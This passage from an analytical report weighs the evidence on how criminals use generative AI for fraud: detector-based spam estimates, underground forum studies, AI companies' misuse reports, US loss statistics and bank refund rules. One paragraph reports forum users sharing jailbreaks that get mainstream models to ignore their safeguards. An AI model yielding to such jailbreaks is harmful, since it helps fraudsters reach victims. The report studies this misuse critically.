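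The organisation that pays for the chatbots would get only part of the benefit, because the chatbots would also protect other companies' customers. The simulation treats each scammer as independent, but Satyam and colleagues acknowledge that real operations often share infrastructure and knowledge. If gangs shared a list of suspected scambaiters, one gang's discovery of a scambaiter could protect the others' mule accounts.

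## How criminals are seen to use generative AI

Tests show what AI could do for a fraudster, but evidence of actual use comes from scam emails that security companies intercept, forums where criminals talk to each other, and AI companies' reports on customers they have caught.

### Half of spam and a seventh of business email compromise

A team led by Wei Hao of Columbia University worked with Barracuda, a company that filters email for businesses, to estimate how much unsolicited and malicious email LLMs wrote from February 2022 to April 2025. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, by the end of that period LLMs wrote 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise, in which a false or hijacked work email persuades staff to send money.

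Nobody can be certain whether a person or an LLM wrote a particular email, so the team assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of those emails that a detector labelled as AI-written was its false-positive rate. The team also had LLMs write malicious emails, to see how many the detectors recognised. All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release, and the published figures come from the most precise one.

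The share of emails that a detector flags is not the share that LLMs wrote. If the detector flags a share *F* of all emails, recognises a share *t* of AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of human-written ones, the true AI share is

*A* = (*F* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 51% of emails and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The AI share is about 50.5% if the detector recognises every AI-written email, and about 63% if it recognises only 80% of them. A detector that rarely raises false alarms but misses some AI text therefore gives a minimum, which is how Hao's team describes its figures. False alarms matter more when the share is small. A detector that flagged 14% of emails with a false-positive rate of 5% would imply an AI share of only about 9.5% if it missed nothing.

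The method also assumes that human writing has not changed since 2022. The detector might now flag people who have picked up a chatbot's phrasing, and it might miss LLM drafts that a person has edited.

The collection also omits emails that Barracuda failed to detect. If a filter caught 99% of human-written spam and 95% of AI-written spam, and LLMs wrote 51% of the spam it caught, they would have written about 84% of the spam it missed.

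The AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and Barracuda believes attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. Rewording would also help attackers who didn't compare the results, since filters look for repeated text. The AI-written emails conveyed about as much urgency as the human-written ones. Hao concluded that attackers were mainly improving their emails and had not changed their strategies, according to *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025).

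Writing was already a negligible part of the cost of spam, so AI cannot have saved spammers much. Any gain would have come from better delivery or more replies, which Hao's team did not measure.

Criminals who commit business email compromise make far more money per message but adopted AI more slowly. Asaf Cidon, one of Hao's co-authors, explains in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that they often break into a company's network first and study its finances, reporting lines and current deals. Writing one short email is a small part of that work. Cidon expects criminals to use deepfakes, which are AI imitations of a real person's face or voice, in such high-value attacks first, whereas they used AI-generated text in lower-value attacks first.

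In that February 2026 interview, Cidon gave no estimate more recent than April 2025. He said the evidence of deepfake attacks was mostly anecdotal, because companies hold most of the data and embarrassed victims often stay silent.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) looked at what phishing emails ask for instead of who wrote them, using an LLM to sort emails from an archive covering 2015 to 2025. Messages about the recipient's account were the largest group every year, at 42% to 79%, and most emails still asked the reader to follow a link.

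*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* examined 6,000 emails from a phishing-reporting service. LLMs classed 3,937 as spear phishing, but only 8.6% of those scored as personalised, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails the researchers had LLMs write. The classification looks too generous, since the paper defines spear phishing as personalised. The sample probably also contains too few tailored emails, because an email sent to thousands of people is more likely to be reported than one sent to a single person. Even so, most reported phishing is far less personalised than an LLM could make it.

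### What criminals say on forums

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that AI was changing the business of cybercrime. They searched their archive of underground forums for AI-related terms and kept 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

One study considered two possible futures for cybercrime. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person runs a largely automated criminal gang from a ready-made package. In "vibercrime", chatbots help people write code and handle routine work, but the business stays the same. The study found small elements of both and no major disruption.

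Criminals mostly used AI in schemes that earn little per attempt and depend on volume. They generated blogs to earn advertising money, wrote ebooks and ran social media bots. Much of this still took manual work, such as editing text so that search engines would not penalise it.

The cases closest to fraud were romance scams and paid sexual chats under a false identity. Some users wanted AI to help them talk to more people at once, while others wanted more convincing pictures and voices to use with a few people. One seller described replying to every message with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making a deepfake video call. Another user said that asking a complicated question easily exposed an automated chat.

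Some users also complained that AI was shrinking their market. They believed that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, and that constant automated messages had made the rest more suspicious. A few responded by offering contact with a real person at a higher price. If the complaints are right, automated conversation can shrink the pool of victims as well as enlarge it. But forum users may be blaming AI for losses that have other causes, and Hughes and colleagues note that legitimate adult platforms such as OnlyFans were also taking customers.

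Products sold as chatbots for criminals, such as WormGPT, drew more curiosity than reports of success. The apparent developers of one such product called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Users also shared jailbreaks, which get mainstream models to ignore their safeguards. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make abuse difficult enough to hinder large-scale use, even though determined users get around them.

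The researchers found no market for AI services that handle cashing out or run botnets. Forum members usually start selling tools and writing guides once a method works, so the lack of a market is some evidence that few had succeeded.

How researchers choose threads affects what they find. Hughes and colleagues also had an LLM pick out threads about coding with AI. About a fifth of its choices were irrelevant, and the rest gave a misleading picture because they were long discussions of programming. Random samples turned up far more common uses that the LLM had missed.

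The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, covering a period when AI coding tools improved greatly. Forum users had widely adopted Anthropic's Claude, mostly for ordinary programming. Many complained that they could not sell products they had built with AI and that prices for software work were falling. Some took low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud. Others sold fake Claude subscriptions to other members.

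Discussion of phone farms and rented home internet connections also grew in 2026. Criminals use both to get past platforms' checks on a visitor's device and IP address. AI can write messages for any number of accounts, but each account still has to look like it belongs to a different person, so some of the cost has moved from writing messages to maintaining accounts.

Anyone can join these forums, so the findings provide little evidence about closed groups. Hughes and colleagues saw few practical discussions of fraud against companies, and suspect that criminals who are more professional carry it out elsewhere.

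### AI talk at each stage of fraud

Sundriyal and colleagues grouped the nine Dread communities they studied by six stages of fraud, from technical preparation to laundering. They searched for 32 expressions, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT", in 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026. They found at least one of the expressions in 1,102 posts and comments.

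| Stage | Main subject | Mentions before ChatGPT | Mentions after | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen cards and data | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

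Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29 a month afterwards. In the table, the hacking community mentions AI far more than any other, but people who forge documents mention it about as often as people who discuss fraud methods, and twice as often as people who trade stolen cards. Sundriyal and colleagues say that AI has saturated the communities that build knowledge and hardly reached those that carry out fraud, which is a broader claim than the table supports.

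The banking and laundering communities mentioned AI eight times in total, compared with about 24 if they had matched the average rate of the communities outside hacking. The timing is less informative. AI first came up in the banking community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but with only three mentions, a wait that long would happen by chance more than a tenth of the time. In the laundering community it first came up after 27 months, but all five mentions were comments, so they may come from a single conversation.

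Launderers on Dread hardly ever mentioned AI, and the data don't fit well with the idea that they were unfamiliar with it or discussed their work in private. On the site, 985 people wrote in both the hacking and the laundering communities, slightly more than chance would predict, so many launderers had seen the discussions of AI. People in the laundering community were also willing to discuss their problems in detail, and laundering posts drew the most replies of any stage, with a median of four comments.

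The search uses product names and technical terms but not the word "AI" by itself, so it would miss someone who wrote only that "AI" had helped with a fake invoice. Mentions also don't necessarily indicate use, since many could be jokes, news or questions about ordinary programming.

Hughes and colleagues raise a more serious problem with counting mentions. In their data, discussion of using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined steadily, which they think may be because the method worked and people stopped asking for advice. A count can therefore fall because a tool is useless or because everyone already knows how to use it. People who enjoy technology also talk about AI more, which may be why such talk is most common in Dread's hacking community, even though Hughes and colleagues found little use of AI for hacking itself.

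### Cases from AI companies

AI companies can see what their users ask for. OpenAI's June 2025 report on malicious use describes a job scam that probably operated from Cambodia. The fraudsters offered high pay for trivial tasks, such as liking social media posts, and then asked the recruits for money. They used ChatGPT to write and translate short recruitment messages in languages including Spanish and Swahili. This kind of scam is old, but AI let the fraudsters reach people whose languages they did not speak.

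In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that helped people run romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month and recommended Claude for emotionally intelligent replies. The user count shows demand for such help, but not how many victims paid.

The same report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. Anthropic said that some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI. The fraud worked, since the employers hired and paid them. This case is an exception to the forum evidence that AI mostly helps people who already have skills, though these workers had a government's support, which most forum users do not.

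Google's January 2025 report on the misuse of its Gemini models dealt mainly with government-backed groups. It found that they worked faster with AI but had not gained new abilities.

These reports show only the cases that a company detected and chose to publish. They leave out fraudsters who run open models on their own computers and those whose requests look innocent. Romance scams are especially easy to miss because most of their messages are friendly chat. The safety filters that Gressel's team tested detected no scams in such chat.

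Companies also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the problem. Reporting that it banned a criminal shows that a company's monitoring works, while a count of undetected criminals would embarrass it. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies can gain by presenting small experiments as a major trend. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. Even if that is accurate, it does not show whether people saved more money than they lost, because one fraudster's message can go to thousands of people.

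### The case that adoption is shallow

Criminals have had cheap LLMs since late 2022, and the best-documented uses are still polishing, translating and rewording. They use the same themes in phishing emails and try to get the same clicks as before. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 similarly found that AI was adding speed and scale without replacing known methods.

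The UN estimates that at least 300,000 people still work in scam operations. This suggests that AI is not yet running long scam conversations on a large scale, because syndicates should then need fewer people. But syndicates may keep them even if AI could replace them, because trafficked workers cost little and bring in ransoms.

There is also reason to expect shallow adoption, since criminals who want to grow spend money on whatever limits them, and for many that is accounts, mules or launderers. The forum users who finished an AI-written product and then found no buyers were limited by demand, and AI had reduced a cost that was already low.

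The extension to July 2026 is the hardest evidence to explain as just a delay. By then, forum users had much better models and had adopted them widely, but they described AI as something everyone now used, not as a source of higher profits.

### The case that it is hidden or early

People with a profitable method have good reason not to advertise it, and the most capable groups do not need public forums. The forum studies hardly cover romance-baiting operations, but every insider from these operations whom Gressel's team interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT daily. They used it to help with drafting and translating, which is evidence of wide adoption but not of automation.

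Scams that depend on conversation have grown faster than scams that depend on a link. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) collected 175,430 scam exchanges from phone messages that Reddit users posted between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation, such as false job offers and texts that pretend to have reached a wrong number, grew by about 100% a year, while scams that push a link grew by 57% a year. Over five years, conversation scams increased 32-fold and link scams tenfold.

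Cheap AI conversation would produce this pattern, but so would an expansion of scam compounds staffed by people. The collection began in mid-2020, so the first year is incomplete and the growth rates are probably too high. More people may also have started posting their messages. Lu and colleagues did not determine which messages an LLM had written, so their study cannot separate these causes.

Much of the evidence also predates the current models. Hao's figures end in April 2025 and the Dread data in January 2026. Hughes and colleagues note that criminals usually adapt technology that legitimate businesses have made reliable. They add that most businesses have not yet automated whole jobs with AI agents. On that view, criminal use of agents would follow once businesses succeed.

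On both views, there is strong evidence that criminals use AI to write. The views differ on whether AI has begun to replace the people who chat with victims, for which there are only individual accounts. Changes in price could help settle the question, because they are harder to hide than the use of a chatbot. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for AI-generated sexual images as a sign of how well safeguards work, and researchers could do the same for fraud. If AI were replacing chat workers, recruiters should offer less for them. If it were bringing in more victims than gangs can cash out, money mules should be able to demand a higher commission.

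## Loss statistics, surveys and changes in payment rules

Police forces and consumer agencies add up what victims say they lost. In the United States, the main sources are the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes complaints online, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Their totals include money that launderers and banks keep from the fraudster, so they measure harm to victims better than they measure criminal income.

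### Reported losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud carried out over the internet or with other technology accounts for $17.7 billion of that. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), puts losses from all fraud that consumers reported in 2025 at $15.9 billion. The FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI, so the two totals overlap and are not independent.

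| Year | FBI, all internet crime | Change | FTC, all reported fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – | about $3 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | over $6 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | nearly $9 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | over $10 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | over $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | $15.9 billion |

The FBI's loss total did not grow faster in percentage terms after ChatGPT, which fraudsters first had for a full year in 2023. The total grew by about 32% a year from 2015 to 2020, starting from only about $1 billion, then by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025.

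Measured in dollars, the growth in losses sped up slightly. The total rose by an average of $3.05 billion a year between 2020 and 2022. Three more years at that pace would have brought it to about $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion less than the actual figure. Growth of 57% a year would have brought it to nearly $40 billion. Whether losses sped up therefore depends on whether fraud normally grows by a steady dollar amount or a steady percentage, and the pandemic years make a poor baseline for either. Growth might also have slowed further without AI, which cannot be determined from national totals.

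Reported losses have grown faster than the number of reports. From 2020 to 2025, complaints to the FBI rose by 27% while losses rose fivefold, so the average loss per complaint went from about $5,300 to $20,700. In 2024 the number of reports to the FTC stayed level but losses rose by 25%, because a larger share of the people who reported had lost money. The FTC attributes the long-term rise in losses largely to people who lost $100,000 or more.

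Cheaper messages should mainly help fraudsters reach more people, and so increase the number of victims. Larger losses per victim are more consistent with long cons such as romance baiting. AI could make those cheaper to run too, but syndicates were already operating scam compounds on a large scale in 2022.

Losses by type of fraud don't show a simple effect of AI either. The FTC reports that losses to impostors rose by nearly 20% in 2025, to $3.5 billion, while all reported losses rose by about 27%, even though cloned voices and fluent fake emails ought to help impostors more than most fraudsters. Impostors' share of total losses has fallen from roughly two fifths in 2020 to 22%. According to the FTC, losses to job scams, which depend on chatting with the victim, grew faster than losses to fraud as a whole, from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024.

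The FBI's phishing and spoofing category, which covers unsolicited emails, texts and calls that ask for personal or login details, is the closest match to the email experiments. Its losses rose from $18.7 million in 2023 to $70 million in 2024 and $216 million in 2025, an elevenfold rise in two years, but still only 1% of all losses. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type and may count a phishing email that leads to a false invoice as business email compromise, so a small change in labelling could greatly change the category's total.

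Chainalysis's figures do not depend on victims coming forward, because the company traces cryptocurrency payments to wallets it has linked to scams. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee on the company's behalf that scammers had received over $12 billion in each of the past five years. For 2025, Chainalysis had found at least $14 billion and expected the total to pass $17 billion as it identified more wallets. Revenue from crypto scams therefore grew by about 40% at most while losses reported to the FBI roughly tripled.

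Part of the rise in reported losses may therefore come from more victims reporting, or from gangs shifting to American victims. But Chainalysis also misses a good deal of the losses. Losses in FBI complaints that involved cryptocurrency came to $11.4 billion in 2025, which would be two thirds of the company's estimate for the whole world.

Chainalysis removed the trend and seasonal variation from the same payment records and found that payments to romance-baiting scams dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, starting around 2022. Burns Koven uses the drop to show that the scammers are in East and South-East Asia. It also suggests that these scams still depend on human workers, since a fully automated operation would have no reason to pause for a holiday. However, the drop could come from the absence of the senior staff who handle payments, so it does not rule out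 the use of AI earlier in the conversation.

### Victims who never report

The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes consumer complaints. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported.

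Dividing the reported $12.5 billion by 4.8% gives $260 billion, but that would be right only if people who lost $50 complained as often as people who lost $500,000, which is unlikely. The correction also varies a great deal by group. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, while the FTC's upper estimate for them is $81.5 billion, 34 times as much (Fox Business, *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*).

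Under-reporting distorts the trend in losses only if the share of losses that victims report changes. If that share rose from 4.8% to 6%, reported losses would rise by a quarter without any more fraud, which matches the increase the FTC recorded in 2024. The number of reports did not rise that year, which counts against this explanation. It rose from 2.6 million to 3 million in 2025, so greater willingness to report could explain some of that year's rise in reported losses.

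Estimates of worldwide losses are even less reliable. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites an estimate of $442 billion for 2025 from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group. The FTC's upper estimate for the United States in 2024 is 44% of that. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so at least one of the two figures is probably far off.

### Complaints that mention AI

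In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses, or 5% of losses from internet fraud alone. The table compares the complaints that mention AI with all complaints of the same type. The averages are the FBI's loss totals divided by its complaint counts.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type | Average loss, mentioning AI | Average loss, all complaints |
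|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $12,800 | $1,100 |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Romance | 626 | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | $39,900 | $20,700 |

Across all complaint types, people who mentioned AI lost almost twice as much as the average complainant. Most of that difference comes from investment scams, which take large sums with or without AI and make up 71% of the AI-related losses. Among investment complaints, average losses were 22% higher when the complaint mentioned AI, while in romance and technical support scams they were about a quarter lower. The gaps for phishing and business email compromise are larger, but they are based on fewer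 complaints and could come from a handful of very large losses.

Victims often do not know that AI was involved. The FBI infers this from investment fraud, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. This is weak evidence, because the share would also be small if most investment scams used no AI. Barracuda's email study allows a better comparison. By April 2025, LLMs were writing 14% of the business email compromise messages that the company caught, but only 0.5% of complaints about such fraud in 2025 mention AI. The first figure covers attempted frauds and the second successful ones, but a gap of more than 25 times is hard to explain unless most victims never noticed the AI. Polished text gives victims little to notice, and hardly anyone in the texting trial by Gressel and colleagues recognised the chatbot unprompted.

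The FBI's label can also overcount fraud that uses AI. It covers any complaint that refers to AI, so it would include one from a victim who bought a fake AI trading program from a fraudster who used no AI. Such offers are common enough that the FTC has sued companies for falsely claiming that their AI products would earn customers money. Some victims may also blame AI because they can't otherwise explain how they were fooled.

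Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not measure the losses AI caused, because a gang that polishes its scripts with ChatGPT might have taken the same money with its old ones. If AI had caused all the losses in the labelled complaints, it would account for about a fifth of the rise in reported losses between 2024 and 2025, and about 8% of the rise since 2022.

Later estimates have the same problems. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion and said that AI-enabled fraud added $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the calculation assumes that victims who mention AI under-report at the same rate as other victims. The $6.3 billion also appears to be part of the $148.2 billion, because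 the FBI applies the AI label to complaints it has already counted under another type.

### INTERPOL's multiple of 4.5

In March 2026, INTERPOL (2026) said in a press release that "AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". In the threat assessment itself, INTERPOL writes slightly more cautiously that such schemes are "estimated to be" 4.5 times more profitable, and cites a Chainalysis article on crypto scams in a footnote.

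Burns Koven had presented the underlying figures to the Senate in January. Chainalysis looked for scams whose wallets had paid Chinese-language vendors, many of them on Telegram, for face-swapping software, deepfakes or LLMs. These scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without such payments.

That figure measures revenue, not profit. A gang that takes in $3.2 million and spends $3.1 million on staff, accounts and launderers makes less profit than one that takes in $719,000 and spends $600,000. The data also cover only scams that collect cryptocurrency. The comparison group includes scammers who use AI without leaving a trace, such as those who pay for a chatbot by card.

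The most serious doubt is about cause and effect. A gang that can afford deepfake software probably already has more money, more staff and better money launderers. Chainalysis's other comparisons support this suspicion.

| What the scammers bought | Revenue compared with other scams | Size of the average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from AI vendors | 4.5 times | – |
| Phishing kits | 688 times | 4 times |
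| Social media accounts in bulk | 238 times | 2 times |

The 688-fold income difference between fraudsters who buy phishing kits and those who don't probably arises because professionals are more likely than amateurs to buy them. Kits are cheap, so if they caused it, every fraudster would own one and the difference would disappear. Buying AI tools is probably also a sign of a professional. Measured by income difference, AI is the weakest of the three signs of a successful gang.

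Scams with links to AI vendors also had higher median daily revenue, at $4,838 compared with $518 for the others, and received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89. That is roughly $138 per payment for the first group and $133 for the second. These estimates mix medians with averages, but they suggest that the AI-linked scams collected many more payments of about the same size. Burns Koven takes the higher number of payments as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, but it could equally be a sign that bigger gangs buy more tools.

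Blockchain records date every payment, so they could settle much of the question of whether buying AI raises a gang's revenue. Analysts could compare a gang's revenue before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, and set the change against gangs of similar size that made no such payment. If revenue were already climbing before the purchase, the multiple would mostly reflect which gangs buy AI. INTERPOL cites the higher profits as the reason that AI-enabled fraud is "very likely" to expand, a conclusion the figure can't support.

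### What businesses report

Surveys of companies mostly record impressions. In a World Economic Forum survey that INTERPOL cites, 77% of business leaders said that fraud had increased in 2025, and 73% said that fraud over the internet had affected them or someone in their network. The second question makes fraud sound more common than it is. Suppose each person's answer covers ten people, including the respondent, and 12% of people have been affected. The share of respondents who can say yes is

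1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 72%

In surveys sponsored by Ironscales, a company that sells email security, the cost to a business of dealing with a phishing email fell from $31.32 in 2022 to $27.51 in 2025, while the total cost rose. Since the total is the cost per email times the number of emails, the number must have risen by more than about 14%.

Staff deal only with emails that get past the filter and that someone notices, so comparing $27.51 directly with the three cents that a tailored AI email cost in the Braunschweig trial overstates the attacker's advantage, at 900 to one. If one email in 1,000 needs a person's attention, the defender pays less than three cents for each email sent, about the same as the attacker. Ironscales also gains when phishing looks expensive to handle.

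Another industry estimate puts the full cost to a business at $5.47 for each dollar of fraud. This ratio can rise even when defenders are winning. In the invented example near the start, banks begin to hold suspicious payments and losses fall by four fifths, but the full cost of each dollar of fraud rises from $1.50 to $4. To judge whether defence is worth its price, a business needs to know how much fraud the last dollar of spending prevented, which an average does not measure.

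### Who pays when a customer is tricked

Governments can change the cost balance by deciding who bears fraud losses, without regulating AI. Rules requiring banks to refund stolen money have usually not covered customers whom fraudsters persuade to pay, so banks have had little financial reason to intervene.

Since October 2024, Britain's payments regulator has required banks to refund most people who are tricked into making a transfer between British accounts, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half.

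The receiving bank's half is the more unusual part of the rule, because that bank holds the mule account. It now loses money each time it fails to spot one, an incentive similar to the fines that pushed a few banks to drop spammers' shops in the pharmacy trade. But splitting the loss can discourage worthwhile checks. If £7,000 of checks would prevent a £10,000 scam, either bank acting alone would spend £7,000 to save £5,000, so the banks will make the checks only if they share the expense.

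Refunds also encourage false claims. In Florêncio and Herley's thought experiment, a customer sends money to an accomplice, says a stranger tricked her, and collects the refund. Banks therefore have to investigate claims and can reject them when the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly careless.

The trend in British losses after the rule took effect is hard to interpret. INTERPOL cites the City of London Police, who recorded a 33% rise in losses, to about $3.5 billion, in their 2024–25 assessment. That assessment covers months before and after the rule, and includes types of fraud the rule doesn't cover. Refunds would not lower the figure, because the police count what fraudsters took, whether or not victims were refunded. Refunds could raise it by giving victims a reason to report.

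In Singapore, banks and telephone companies have had to cover losses from certain phishing scams since December 2024 if they failed in a specific duty, such as sending an alert or blocking a suspicious text. The scheme does not cover victims who made the payment themselves. A law that took effect in 2025 tries to protect such people by letting the police order banks to restrict the account of someone who is being scammed and will not believe it.

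Singaporeans lost about $721 million to fraud in 2025, less than in 2024. The new rules may have contributed to the fall, but several measures began close together and 2025 is only one year. Losses were still high, at roughly $118 per resident, compared with about $61 in the United States by the FBI's count. Some of that difference may arise because people in Singapore are more willing to go to the police.

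Losses recorded by Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre and partner agencies fell by roughly a third, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2 billion in 2024, while the FBI's total for the United States rose by 61%. Fraudsters targeting the two countries had the same chatbots, so something other than the cost of producing text must have mattered more in at least one of them.

Losses fell before Australia's parliament passed its act placing duties on banks, telephone companies and online platforms in February 2025, so the act cannot explain the fall. The centre, which opened in July 2023 to share information between companies and the police, is a more likely cause, although the fall from 2022 had begun before the centre could have had much effect. Changes in how Australians report scams may also have contributed.

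### Where fraud moves

A rule that covers one kind of payment gives fraudsters a reason to use another. Complaints in the US already show the effect of payment rules on losses. People who report fraud to the FTC name credit cards most often as the payment method, but they report losing the most money through bank payments and cryptocurrency, which are harder to reverse. Cryptocurrency is involved in 54% of the losses reported to the FBI.

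Fraudsters can use romance baiting to get around Britain's refund rule. The victim first moves money to an account in their own name at a cryptocurrency exchange, which the rule does not cover, and sends it to the fraudster from there. British figures for ordinary bank transfers could therefore improve while victims lost just as much in total. A fair test of the rule would have to track the same victims' money into cryptocurrency, using figures from the exchanges as well as the banks.

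Launderers have already moved when governments closed one of their routes. After the United States cut the Cambodian group Huione off from its financial system and Telegram removed some of the group's accounts, sellers who had advertised on Huione's marketplace continued on others. Burns Koven describes their operations as "largely uninterrupted". Customer ratings help launderers move, because those with a good reputation can bring customers to a new platform.

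Scam operations have spread too. INTERPOL found them mostly in South-East Asia in 2022 and now reports new ones in the Middle East, Central America and West Africa. It counted trafficked workers of 66 nationalities in early 2025 and nearly 80 by the end of the year. Neither INTERPOL's count nor Chainalysis's measures how much business the sellers and gangs lost in moving, which a government would need to know to judge whether closing a route was worth the effort.
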